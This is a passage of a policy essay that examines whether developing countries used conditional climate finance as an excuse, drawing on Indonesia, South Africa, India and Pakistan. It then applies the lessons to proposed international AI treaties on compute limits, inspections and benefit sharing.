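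Donors promised Indonesia $20 billion at first and about $21.4 billion later. Only about $1.1 billion of public money had arrived by early 2025, according to *The broken promise of coal transition finance* (2026), a Jakarta Post opinion article by researchers who call the partnerships a cautionary tale. A year later, donors had released $3.4 billion of a promised $21.8 billion, according to AFP's *Indonésie* (2026). The two counts may not cover the same kinds of payment. Both are hard to check because the partnership has fifty separate funding packages, each with its own accounting rules. The United States withdrew from the partnership in 2025.

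Cirebon-1, a 660-megawatt coal plant on Java, was supposed to be the first to close. It opened in 2012 with a thirty-year contract and was due to close in 2035, seven years early. Eco-Business' *Indonesia's Cirebon 1 coal power project highlights gaps in ADB's 'coal-to-clean' ETM* describes how the Asian Development Bank made it the first pilot of a scheme for retiring coal plants early. In December 2025 the government dropped the plan to close it early. By June 2026 the partnership had not led any coal plant to close.

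A lack of money could well explain that decision, because closing a working plant early is expensive. Contracts often guarantee a plant's revenue for decades, as Fair Observer's *A 500-Megawatt Test of Credibility in Indonesia's Energy Transition* points out. Someone has to compensate the owners and pay for other sources of power.

The kind of money matters as much as the amount. Only 2.6% of the Indonesian package is grants, and most of the rest is loans at commercial rates. A solar farm can repay a loan by selling electricity, but a closed coal plant earns nothing. Suppose compensating a plant's owners costs $300 million, and a donor lends the full amount for 15 years at 4% when the market rate is 10%. The lower rate is worth about $95 million to the borrower, which still bears the other $205 million. With a loan at the market rate, the borrower would bear the full $300 million.

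But the government gave other reasons. It said that Cirebon-1 had many years of life left and that older, less efficient plants would close instead. In August 2026 the deputy energy minister, Yuliot Tanjung, said that coal plants would close in stages to keep industry stable, according to Antara News' *RI phasing out coal plants to ensure industrial stability* (2026). Fabby Tumiwa, who runs an Indonesian energy think tank, suspects that money was behind the Cirebon decision. He told AFP that the government probably feared higher electricity prices because it did not know who would finance the replacement power.

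The government's stated reasons are weak. Any plant that closes early has years of life left, and officials knew the age and technology of Cirebon-1 when they chose it. Closing older plants is cheaper but achieves less, because those plants would have shut sooner anyway.

Donors are harder to blame for Indonesia's plans to build new coal plants. The national electricity plan of November 2024 would add 26.8 gigawatts of coal capacity over seven years to the 49.7 gigawatts then in operation. More than 20 gigawatts of the addition would supply industry directly instead of the grid. These figures come from an analysis by the think tank Ember, reported in TRT World's *Indonesia industrial coal power plans undercut emissions pledge*. Closing Cirebon-1 would have removed only about a fortieth of the capacity that the plan would add. The government could have refused a permit for a new coal plant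 without a foreign grant, although it might then have lost the factory that the plant was to supply.

### South Africa's postponed closures

In 2021 South Africa set a target range of 350 to 420 million tonnes for its 2030 emissions, with no separate figures for what it would do with and without help. The link to foreign money is clearer in the partnership it agreed that November, in which France, Germany, Britain, the United States and the European Union offered $8.5 billion.

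South Africa has since closed one coal plant, Komati, in October 2022. Only one of its nine units was still running by then, so the country lost little power. A few days later the World Bank approved $497 million to clean up and reuse the site. Three more old plants, Camden, Grootvlei and Hendrina, were supposed to follow within about five years, but Eskom, the state power company, put off their closure until 2030. *Eskom flags further coal-closure delays ahead of official update* (Creamer, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Eskom's chief executive, Dan Marokane, warned of further delays and promised to present an approach to closures beyond 2030 that September. Eskom has also obtained limited exemptions from air pollution standards for eight coal plants.

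Power shortages are a good explanation for the first postponement. In 2023, the worst year, Eskom cut off customers in rotation on most days. Closing any plant would have made the cuts longer, which would have been hard for any government to defend. Foreign money could not have solved the problem quickly, because new power stations and lines take years to build.

Electricity shortages explain less of the recent delay in closing coal plants. Regular power cuts stopped in March 2024 and returned only briefly in 2025, yet Eskom was still postponing closures in 2026. The improvement depended partly on keeping coal plants running, and coal still supplies about 83% of the country's electricity, according to Ncube (2026), in *South Africa's Ramokgopa Says Coal Exit Won't Follow Foreign Agendas*, so an engineer could still argue for caution. But the main obstacle is now moving electricity from new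 wind and solar farms to customers. South Africa needs more than 14,000 kilometres of new power lines over the next decade, and the first round of contracts open to private firms covers 1,164 kilometres, or about 8%, according to the Mail & Guardian's *South Africa advances just energy transition despite US withdrawal* (2026). Money would help more with building the lines than with closing the plants.

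The American withdrawal shows what a government does when a donor breaks its promise. On 28 February 2025 the US embassy told South Africa that the United States was leaving the partnership. This cancelled $56 million in grants and up to $1 billion in possible investments, and reduced total pledges from $13.8 billion to $12.8 billion, according to Daily Maverick's *After US pulls funding, experts agree SA's Just Transition faces shortfalls* (2025). The loss was about 8% of the pledges, which were already small next to the roughly $100 billion that the government's investment plan required.

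South Africa did not use the US withdrawal as a reason to slow down. TRT World's *US pulls out of climate funding deal, raising global concerns* quotes its energy minister, Kgosientsho Ramokgopa, as saying the country's commitment was "not conditional on other sovereign powers". By early 2026 the Netherlands and Denmark had joined the partnership, and total pledges were back at $13.7 billion. An adviser to the minister said European partners had replaced the US money, according to Business Day's *SA energy plan weathers US exit as Europe steps up climate funding* (2026).

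It is less certain how much of the money has arrived. Business Day reports that Germany had disbursed R26.5 billion by January 2026. But the approved loans and grants it lists total only R22.8 billion, so the first figure probably includes money promised but not yet paid. Nearly 90% of the approved money was loans. Eskom, which owns the coal plants, would be the natural borrower, but the terms of its debt relief from the national treasury bar it from new borrowing in the capital market. It is therefore unable to use much of the money on offer.

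South African ministers now explain the pace of the energy transition by the country's own interests. In July 2026 Gwede Mantashe, the minister for minerals and petroleum, complained that developed nations often try to dictate how fast developing ones change. He wanted South Africa to put energy security and economic survival first, according to *Just Energy Transition must balance economic priorities and decarbonisation* (2026) from SAnews, the government's news service. In his newsletter in early August, President Cyril Ramaphosa highlighted a new 155-megawatt wind farm that a coal company had built to power its own mines. SAnews' *Just Energy Transition gathering pace and creating opportunity* (2026) reports him saying that foreign investors were not the only ones behind clean energy. Politicians dislike looking dependent on foreigners, so these statements don't prove that money was irrelevant.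 But the government had a very good excuse in 2025 and publicly declined to use it.

### India's early success

India pledged in 2015 that 40% of its power capacity would come from non-fossil sources by 2030, with the help of technology transfer and cheap international finance. Dams, nuclear plants and wind farms already made up about 30%, so the target was less demanding than it sounded. India reached it in November 2021. The government then raised the target to 50%, which the country passed in June 2025, five years early, according to IANS's *Western nations overlook pace of India's transition to non-fossil fuels* (2026).

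These percentages refer to the capacity of power plants, not the electricity they produce. A solar farm produces much less over a year than a coal plant of the same capacity, so non-fossil sources supply a much smaller share of India's electricity than of its capacity. India could meet the target while burning more coal. Even so, solar capacity grew from 2.8 gigawatts in 2014 to about 165 in July 2026, according to a ministry statement reported in IANS's *India's non-fossil fuel power capacity crosses 300 GW mark* (2026).

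Foreign support played some part in this. The World Bank, for example, lent $625 million for rooftop solar in 2016, and foreign investors bought into Indian solar companies. But the renewable energy minister, Pralhad Joshi, credits Indian policy. The Hans India's *At forefront of global clean energy movement, India emerges as mentor* reports that he listed causes including political will, grid planning, a state company that reduces risk for developers, and finance raised in rupees. He also said that auctions and better technology had cut the price of solar power by almost 80% in a decade. His list does not include foreign aid. A minister has reason to leave it out of an account of his own success, but the government's case for more aid would be stronger if it could show that earlier aid had made the difference.

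It is unclear from the pledge whether foreign finance was a condition or just a hope, since "with the help of" does not mean "only if". India never named a sum, so nobody can say whether the support that arrived was enough. If the phrase was a condition, ordinary loans, private investment and imported solar panels seem to have met it.

India repeated the phrase in its next plan, which promises 60% non-fossil capacity by 2035. The government also says in the plan that developing countries cannot fulfil their conditional commitments without enough money and technology, according to Hindustan Times' *India submits revised NDCs; flags inadequate means of implementation*. The new target, however, looks easy to reach. In July 2026, about 300 of India's 552 gigawatts of capacity were non-fossil, and the country had added a record 55 gigawatts of non-fossil capacity in the previous financial year.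 If it built no more fossil plants, it would need another 78 gigawatts to reach 60%, which would take about a year and a half at that pace. If it also added 80 gigawatts of coal and gas, it would need 198 gigawatts, which would take about three and a half years and meet the target in early 2030, five years early.

India has a case for low-interest finance, which would let it build faster and pay for the storage and power lines that solar needs. Outlook Business' *India Advocates Inclusive, People-Centric Energy Transition Backed by Global Climate Finance* reports that in January 2026 Joshi put the country's needs at about $300 billion by 2030. This would be an argument for a higher target conditional on the money, but India instead attached the request to a target it will probably meet anyway.

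### Pakistan's forecast and its solar panels

Pakistan's condition is the most explicit of the four. In 2021 the government promised to hold its 2030 emissions 50% below their expected level, with 35 points of the cut conditional on international finance. In September 2025 it promised the same 50% for 2035, of which it would deliver 17 points itself. *A Textual Analysis of Pakistan's Nationally Determined Contribution NDC 3.0* (2025) quotes the government's description of the other 33 as "explicitly contingent" on funding, technology and training. The government put the price at $565.7 billion. About $228 billion of that appears to be for disaster preparedness, water and sewerage, which Pakistan badly needs but would do little to cut emissions.

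The weak point of the pledge is the emissions forecast it is measured against. Pakistan forecasts that without new policies it would emit 2,559 million tonnes in 2035, so a 50% cut leaves 1,280 million. By the government's own figures, the country emitted 585 million tonnes in 2024, so emissions would have to grow by more than 14% a year to reach the forecast. According to the *2035 NDC Assessment* (2026) by the University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability, the forecast is out of line with projections of population and economic growth.

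Pakistan's emissions grew by just under 4% a year between 2021 and 2024. At that rate they would reach about 900 million tonnes in 2035, well below the conditional target, so Pakistan could meet the target in full without receiving any of the money. The Maryland group notes that in one global dataset, emissions excluding forestry and land-use change have been falling since 2021. If that is right, the target is even easier to meet.

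According to Climate Analytics' *What is Pakistan's pathway to limit global warming to 1.5°C?*, Pakistan's 2021 forecast assumed that the economy would grow by 9% a year, far above past growth. An inflated forecast makes a government's request for money look larger, but Pakistan may not have inflated it for that purpose, since finance ministries often publish hopeful growth figures for reasons unrelated to climate aid.

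The Pakistani government's claims also weaken its case for making part of its target conditional on aid. ProPakistani's *Pakistan Demands $565.7 Billion in Climate Finance in New UN Submission* (2025) reports that the government said in its 2025 plan that it had cut emissions by 37% between 2021 and 2025 without international aid. Since emissions rose from 521 to 585 million tonnes between 2021 and 2024, this must be a cut against the forecast. If the claim is right, Pakistan achieved its unconditional 15% and another 22 of the 35 percentage points it had said would require aid. If the forecast was too high, much of the cut never happened, and Pakistan needed much less money to meet its target.

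Some of the cut was real, and most of it came from private buyers of solar panels. Pakistan had imported 51.5 gigawatts of panels from China by November 2025 and had installed an estimated 27 to 33 gigawatts, mostly on homes and the rest at businesses and large solar plants. The large plants accounted for only about 0.78 gigawatts, and no new ones opened in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Pakistan's installed PV capacity estimated above 27 GW* (2026). Solar supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity in 2025, up from about 3% at the start of the decade.

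People bought the panels to save money. Geo News' *Pakistan becomes world's third-largest importer of solar panels* (2026) reports that the finance and climate ministries attributed the surge in imports to high electricity prices. Meanwhile, Chinese manufacturers were selling off surplus stock, and the price per watt of the panels they exported to Pakistan fell by 54% between 2022 and 2024. In *Pakistan's solar boom is so widespread*, Singh reports that one factory owner near Karachi said his panels produced power at less than a third of the grid price. Pakistan thus received a great deal of foreign technology by buying it, not through the transfers that its climate plan requested.

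The rest of Pakistan's transition would still cost money despite the solar boom. As customers leave the grid, the state power companies lose revenue but still owe money to the coal plants that Chinese companies built under long contracts. Overdue payments to Chinese power plants had passed $1.5 billion by August 2026, according to BolNews' *Pakistan Solar Boom Strains Grid, Threatens Coal Plants*. Officials have considered paying new solar owners less for the power they send to the grid, which would slow the boom. At the November 2026 climate conference, Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif asked for $50 billion to replace coal power with solar and $138 billion for low-carbon electricity, according to BolNews' *PM Shehbaz*. Households with solar panels do not pay these costs, and the heavily indebted state cannot easily cover them.

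Even in Pakistan, some measures might pay for themselves. An analyst at the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis estimates that retiring the Sahiwal coal plant early could save up to $5 billion in payments that the state owes whether or not it uses the power, as Dawn's *'False solution' hampering Pakistan's climate goals* reports. But Chinese officials have so far refused major concessions on power debts, so Pakistan could not secure those savings on its own. The government has also kept domestic coal at the centre of its energy policy, a choice that is harder to attribute to foreign lenders.

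Pakistan's complaint that donors have paid little is probably true. The climate ministry said that its 2021 pledges required $200 billion and that only $4 billion had arrived by 2021, according to Dawn's *Bold climate targets face cash crunch reality*. The $4 billion covers only the period up to the year Pakistan made the pledges, so it doesn't measure how donors responded to them. Sharif has also objected to receiving the money as loans, telling a UN meeting in September 2025 that "adding to loans is not a solution", as Gulf News' *Loans not the answer* reports. He said in the same speech that Pakistan had already delivered its unconditional 15%.

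### Whether any of the four used money as an excuse

The table applies the test for an excuse to each country and adds the reason the government gave.

| Country | Did the promised money arrive? | Would acting have paid for itself? | Reason the government gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | About 16% by early 2026 | Not for closing Cirebon-1; unclear for avoiding new coal | The plant's remaining life and technology; stable industry |
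| South Africa | Partly, mostly as loans | Not during the power cuts; unclear since | Energy security and national interest |
| India | Some, but it had named no sum | Mostly, as solar became cheap | Missing finance, alongside targets it met early |
| Pakistan | Little, by its own account | For rooftop solar, but not for the grid | Missing finance, alongside a claim of large cuts |

None of the four countries neatly fits the claim that governments use the finance condition as a convenient excuse for failing to act. India and Pakistan complained most about money, but India met its power-capacity targets early, and Pakistan says it has gone beyond the emissions cut it promised to make without outside help. Indonesia and South Africa postponed coal closures, but their governments mostly gave reasons other than money.

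Governments that are slow to close coal plants have many excuses, and a lack of foreign money is not always the best one to use at home. A minister who blames foreigners for failing to pay admits that the country depends on them, while citing the need for reliable electricity will probably please voters, coal companies and unions. This may be why Mantashe and Yuliot both spoke of industry. A finance condition gives such governments little additional reason to delay.

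The conditions seem to have affected the countries' targets more than their actions. India and Pakistan asked for help with targets they could reach largely without it, much as the willing country in the worked example benefits from looking reluctant. Neither government held back the cheap measures, because households, factories and solar companies gained from acting whatever officials wrote in the climate plan. Governments can delay coal closures while they wait for donors, but they cannot easily stop farmers from buying solar pumps.

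These conditions are harmful because they make the plans uninformative. A donor reading Pakistan's plan cannot tell that the grid and the coal contracts are the real problem, because the government made a cut equal to a third of forecast emissions conditional on $565.7 billion. *NDC lessons from the UAE and Brazil*, by the Pakistani think tank SDPI, argues that relying heavily on conditional targets limits the country's ability to act without outside support. The solar boom suggests that this limit applies more to the government than to the country as a whole.

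The four cases offer little support for the participation claim. All four governments would probably have submitted plans anyway, and the limits in India's and Pakistan's plans hardly constrain those countries. Indonesia's partnership named a sum but did not produce the most important closure, that of Cirebon-1. But most of the money never came, so the case cannot show whether Indonesia would have closed the plant if donors had paid in full and in grants. South Africa's closure of Komati comes closest to a funded success, but that plant had almost stopped running before the money arrived.

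### Why these countries are unusual

All four countries are large, and Indonesia, South Africa and India depend heavily on coal. Donors have strong reasons to court them, and banks are willing to lend to at least some of their companies. The four countries also get enough press coverage for outsiders to check their claims. The poorest countries and small islands have few of these advantages, but Devpolicy points out that they are more likely than others to make their plans conditional on support.

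Tajikistan is closer to that group. Qazinform's *Tajikistan targets 15% cut in greenhouse gas emissions* reports that in October 2026 the Tajik government promised to bring emissions 15% below their 1990 level by 2035 on its own and 40% below with foreign support. The government estimated that its whole plan would cost $20 billion to $22.5 billion over ten years. A government that cannot borrow that much, and whose citizens have less to spend on solar panels, may be unable to do more without help. India's record doesn't show whether Tajikistan is in that position.

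Solar panels became so cheap after 2015 that governments could exceed targets that had looked expensive when they wrote them. India may have sincerely believed in 2015 that it needed foreign finance, and been wrong. The fall in prices would have made almost any condition on solar power look like an excuse afterwards. Steel, cement and the early closure of coal plants have had no comparable fall in costs, so conditions on those measures may prove more genuine.

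All four governments attached a condition or request for money to their plans, so the group includes no country that promised similar cuts without one. A better study would compare countries with similar incomes and power systems, some with conditions and some without, and track the same measures in each. It would also include countries where donors paid nearly everything they had promised, because only those could show what the money achieves.

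## What the record implies for AI agreements

Under the ozone and climate treaties, developing countries could argue that their duties depended on the money they received. Under most proposals for limiting advanced AI, a country would instead accept limits and inspections first, and would then get access to computing power or AI systems. That is a performance condition, like the one on the Multilateral Fund's instalments. It leaves open what a country could do if it complied but never got access.

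### What the proposals offer in return for limits

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose researchers fear that AI far more capable than people would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training new AI models with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Developers were already training models above that limit in 2025. Each member would have 120 days to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip), or the equivalent, into declared facilities open to inspectors. Sales of AI chips between members would be approved by default, and sales to outsiders would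 be refused by default.

Under the draft, a member's restraint would not depend on receiving anything. Members could buy chips, but nobody would have to supply them, so nobody would breach the agreement by failing to deliver. A member that could not afford chips would still have to obey the ban and accept inspections. It could raise a concern with the coalition's Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, but it could not cite a promised quantity. To leave, it would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. The two leading powers would pay for the coalition's regular budget. Each country would still have to find the chips on its territory, relocate some of the smaller clusters and run an agency to police researchers, and the draft specifies no funding for this work.

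Other plans also rely on exclusion. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement whose members accept safeguards and chip tracking, while non-members lose access to the best chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such plans, describes one that would require certified states to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. The ozone treaty's ban on trade with non-members put similar pressure on them.

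*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by the think tank Centre for the Governance of AI, lists three benefits that leading states could share: the resources for building AI, such as computing power; access to finished systems; and part of the profits. The researchers suggest making access conditional on taking part in safety agreements. They also warn that leading states could renege, which might leave a country that had planned around the benefits more vulnerable than before. They therefore expect such schemes to need commitment and accountability mechanisms. A finance condition could be one of these, since it would give the recipient a response to a default, but this is an inference from the environmental treaties.

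Two proposals from 2023 would have a new institution distribute the benefits of AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, wanted an international research body to share the gains from its work equitably among participating states. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people whom commercial developers neglect. Both treat benefits as a reason to take part, but neither makes a member's duties depend on them.

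Governments at the UN have discussed help with AI without asking for limits in return. In 2024 they asked the secretary-general for "innovative voluntary financing options" to build AI capacity, according to the UN's *Objective 5.9*. He responded with a report on the options, and in February 2026 he called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing power, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). If nobody pays into a voluntary fund, no donor has broken a duty, and recipients have no limit that the shortfall could excuse them from.

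NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommended linking governance to equitable access. That dialogue held its first session in July 2026, according to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026). *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds modelled partly on the Global Environment Facility, which pays for climate reports. The Multilateral Fund would be a firmer model, because its donors pay assessed shares of an agreed budget.

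Governments disagree about sharing AI technology even when the recipients accept no limits in return. On 25 November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on the non-military uses of AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian technology site CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports 42 abstentions. It also cites the Russian envoy as saying that Western states objected mainly to the passages on sharing technology and aiding development. Some of those states may have voted no because Russia sponsored the draft, so the vote is weak evidence of what they would refuse in a treaty that also restrained the recipients.

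### Half of the promised computing power

An example with invented prices shows how the three environmental designs would handle a default. Suppose a coalition promises a developing country the use of 2,000 H100s in the coalition's own data centres. In return, the country will license and inspect its ten large data centres, which hold 500 chips each, and enforce the ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, the access is worth about $35 million a year. Licensing and inspection cost the country $25 million, so it expects to gain $10 million.

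Then only 1,000 chips become available. The access is now worth $17.5 million, so the country loses $7.5 million a year if it does everything it promised.

| | Firm limit with relief on notice | General statement of dependence | Self-declared conditional target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Montreal Protocol | UN climate convention | Paris Agreement |
| Who decides that delivery fell short | All members, at their next meeting | In practice, the country | The country |
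| Duties until then | In force, but nobody can start proceedings | In dispute | Only those it promised to meet unaided |
| Data centres it must inspect | Ten | None, seven or ten, depending on the reading | As many as its own plan says |

Under a rule like the Montreal Protocol's, the government tells the coalition that it cannot comply. At their next annual meeting, the members can find more chips, allow more time or refuse. The country may lose up to $7.5 million while it waits, which is a tolerable price for keeping the agreement intact. But if the country stops inspecting, nobody can penalise it before the meeting, which could be a year away. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, the 500 chips in one unlicensed data centre would need 23 days, so the centre could complete fifteen such runs before the members met.

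A general statement that duties depend on finance, like Article 4(7) of the climate convention, lets the government skip the letter. If the government reads the statement as a legal condition, it stops inspecting. If it reads the statement as a guide to what a poor state owes, it spends the $17.5 million inspecting seven centres and leaves three unchecked. Those three hold 1,500 chips, which could reach the training limit in about eight days if somebody linked them. Other members might insist that it inspect all ten, but no official could rule on who was right.

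With a self-declared target, the government sets the condition before any chips become available. It might promise to license all ten centres without help and to inspect them once it can use 2,000 chips. If it gets only 1,000, it can inspect none of the centres without breaking its promise. A stated figure would at least let outsiders confirm that the condition had not been met, which they can rarely do for climate plans. A government that wanted a better offer could go further and make the training ban itself conditional.

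Some promises of computing power are vague. In 2026 the UN Development Programme and the GSMA, which represents mobile phone operators, agreed to improve access to computing for African pilot projects. iAfrica's *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI* reports that the partners published no volume, provider or timeline. A country that relied on such a promise could not show how much of it had been delivered.

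### Deciding that delivery fell short

Computing power is easier to measure than "adequate finance", because data centres log how many hours each chip runs. A treaty could state the number of chip-hours to be provided and let a technical office certify how many were. That would avoid much of the argument that has surrounded climate finance. The Multilateral Fund's fixed rates per kilogram suggest that governments can accept such formulas.

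A fixed number of chips would become outdated, however. AI chips last only a few years, and Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. A country could receive all 2,000 H100s and complain five years later that they were obsolete. If the treaty instead promised "access to advanced AI", the government would have a lasting excuse for not complying as soon as a better system appeared elsewhere. A schedule of chip-hours that members renegotiate every three years, like the ozone fund's budget, would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

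Support can fall short in quality as well as quantity. Dennis and colleagues point out that benefits may come with strict terms, such as a ban on developing competing models or a duty to use only the provider's cloud service. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme for climate projects in developing countries, many technology transfers came with patent and copyright clauses that kept recipients from adapting the technology. The treaty would need to state which terms a donor may attach, or the parties would argue about whether restricted access counted toward the donor's duty.

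Who hears the complaint also matters. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council acts only by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a finding against itself. A committee with equal seats for donors and recipients, like the ozone fund's, could hear complaints about the computing budget without giving recipients control over the safety limits. No draft described above includes such a committee, and the United States and China might refuse one.

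The hardest case is when a donor withholds chips because it suspects the recipient of misusing them. If that counts as a shortfall, a recipient suspected of cheating would be released from inspection. North Korea blamed sanctions in much the same way, without success. But if withholding chips on suspicion never counts as a shortfall, a donor can avoid its duty by accusing the recipient. The treaty could let the technical office decide within days whether the evidence justified the hold. Scher and colleagues give a member only five days to clarify a concern about its conduct, and the same deadline could apply to a donor.

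### Separating the ban from the cost of checking it

The Montreal Protocol's finance condition applied to the limits on chemicals, which were expensive to meet, but not to data reporting. Under an AI agreement, a poor country with no advanced AI industry would spend almost nothing to refrain from large training runs, but it would need staff every year for licensing and inspections. This suggests making the licensing and inspection duties conditional on finance, but not the ban on large training runs.

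That separation is flawed because a ban without inspections relies on each government's word, and nobody can confirm afterwards what the chips did during a gap in inspections. A government that wanted to train a forbidden model could keep the ban in name, claim it could not afford inspections, and train the model during the months without them.

One remedy is for the coalition to employ and pay the inspectors itself. Suppose inspections account for $20 million of the $25 million in the example. The country's costs would fall to $5 million, and half of the computing access would more than cover them. The grievance would mostly disappear, although the country would have to accept foreign staff in its data centres whatever happened to the chips. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which the two powers fund the body that coordinates inspections.

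The draft by Scher and colleagues also supports another remedy. Where inspectors cannot be confident about how someone is using AI hardware, the owner must turn it off, and inspectors or approved devices must confirm that it stays off. In the example, the country would inspect seven centres and shut down the other three until the money came. The finance condition would then let the country postpone the cost of inspection but never run unchecked chips. This adapts the draft's rule, which was written for failures of verification, not payment. The remedy is hard on the recipient, which would lose the use of 1,500 of its own chips because somebody else had defaulted. The donor could be required to supply replacement computing for that period, but having already defaulted, it might not do so.

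### How far the ozone comparison holds

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents the Montreal Protocol as a possible model for AI because finance and technology transfer made co-operation attractive to developing countries. It adds that, compared with ozone-depleting chemicals, AI develops faster, involves more varied actors and has more immediate effects on competition.

A country can largely make up for exceeding its ozone limits, but a breach of an AI agreement may be impossible to reverse. If a country exceeds its limit on an ozone-depleting chemical by ten tonnes one year and stays ten tonnes under it the next, the ozone layer ends up in nearly the same state, so the parties can give countries years to return to their limits. A trained AI model does not degrade over time, and anyone who obtains its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can copy and run it. Scher and colleagues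 consider it infeasible to stop people from using models that developers have already released openly. They argue that a successful dash to superintelligence by anyone "cannot be allowed to happen even once".

Most breaches would be less serious than that. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a margin for error. A country that slightly exceeded it could remedy the breach by deleting the model in front of inspectors, provided nobody had copied it. But nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the parties would not know in advance which breaches were serious. A given excess would also become more dangerous as methods improved, whereas a tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage in any year.

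The strength of the argument against a finance condition depends on how bad the worst outcome is. Governments that fear extinction have no reason to accept any excuse for a forbidden training run, but those that mainly fear fraud, cyberattacks or job losses could treat a breach as something to correct, much as the ozone parties do. The argument would then be far weaker.

The other difference is who receives the help. The ozone treaty most needed China and India, which were also the largest recipients. In AI, Dennis and colleagues name the United States and China as the main states at the frontier as of January 2025, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates also trying to reach it. China would be a donor, and none of the others is poor, so benefit sharing would not secure the restraint that matters most. The leading states would have to restrain one another through inspection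 and matching promises, while a finance condition would apply to countries with far fewer chips.

Their restraint would still matter. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China halted without global enforcement, the next closest actor would probably catch up with the current frontier within a couple of years. This could happen in a developing country that hosted large data centres for foreign companies. But such a country could have a different interest from the CFC producers, which mostly wanted to keep cheap refrigerators. Dennis and colleagues observe that some states may stay out of safety agreements because they want to build their own AI industries. It is unclear how much compensation they would need to give up that chance, or whether any sum would satisfy a government that saw advanced AI as a source of military or political power.

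Donors would be harder to replace, too. When the United States left South Africa's energy partnership, other governments made up most of the lost pledges, but computing power comes from fewer sources. An American company, Nvidia, designs the vast majority of AI chips, and a Taiwanese one, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them. If the United States blocked exports, European governments could not quickly buy an equivalent. A default would therefore be more likely to hurt the recipient than it was under the ozone fund.

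### The case for a condition and the case against

A country that doubts donors will keep paying has good reason to make its duties conditional on finance, as in the worked example of the polluting industry. Recipients under an AI agreement have grounds for that doubt, given the American withdrawals from climate finance and the risk of reneging that Dennis and colleagues describe. The imbalance between donor and recipient after signing is also greater than it was for CFCs. A donor could cut off remote access to chips at once, while the recipient would already have opened its data centres and might have dropped its own AI projects. If the recipient had also accepted an unconditional duty, donors would have little reason to keep paying, as Harstad's model of the forest buyer implies.

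The ozone record also weakens the fear that governments would exploit a finance condition, since they seem to have used the ozone treaty's narrow clause rarely, if at all. But no one can show that the clause persuaded any government to join.

One argument against making AI duties depend on finance is that a misused exemption could have permanent effects. Such a condition would also reward a country for looking dangerous. Like Harstad's forest owner, a government could raise the price of its restraint, in this case by building data centres or hiring AI researchers, which would spread the capacity the agreement was meant to contain.

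Sharing AI technology can itself be dangerous. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which it narrows the gap between leading and lagging states and draws the laggards into a race they would otherwise have avoided. With CFC substitutes, by contrast, more aid meant fewer CFCs. An AI donor may have sound reasons to deliver less than a recipient wants, and if the recipient's duties lapsed whenever it did, the donor would be under pressure to send too much. Access to finished medical or farming systems would be safer to provide than chips, but it would give recipients less of the independence that many of them seek.

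Finally, a treaty could gain members without any finance condition if exclusion did enough harm to countries that stayed out. Losing access to nearly all advanced chips is a heavier penalty than the ozone trade ban, but the threat depends on the main suppliers acting together. At the Security Council in September 2026, according to CNews, the American representative rejected global governance of AI while the Chinese side called for restrictions and close co-operation. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that China had launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 signatories. If the two powers compete for partners, a country that one of them excludes can turn to the other, although China's chip industry is still much smaller.

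These arguments favour making some duties depend on finance and not others. The ban on large training runs should stand whatever donors deliver, because a breach may be irreversible and obeying the ban costs a poor country little cash. Duties that cost money, such as staffing a licensing office, could depend on donors delivering a stated sum or number of chip-hours. The treaty could set a short deadline for ruling on complaints and require unchecked chips to be switched off until the ruling. Some states would reject this split because their main loss would be the chance to build advanced AI, and they would have no remedy for that loss if the benefits stopped. They might accept it if the promised chips were already running when they signed.
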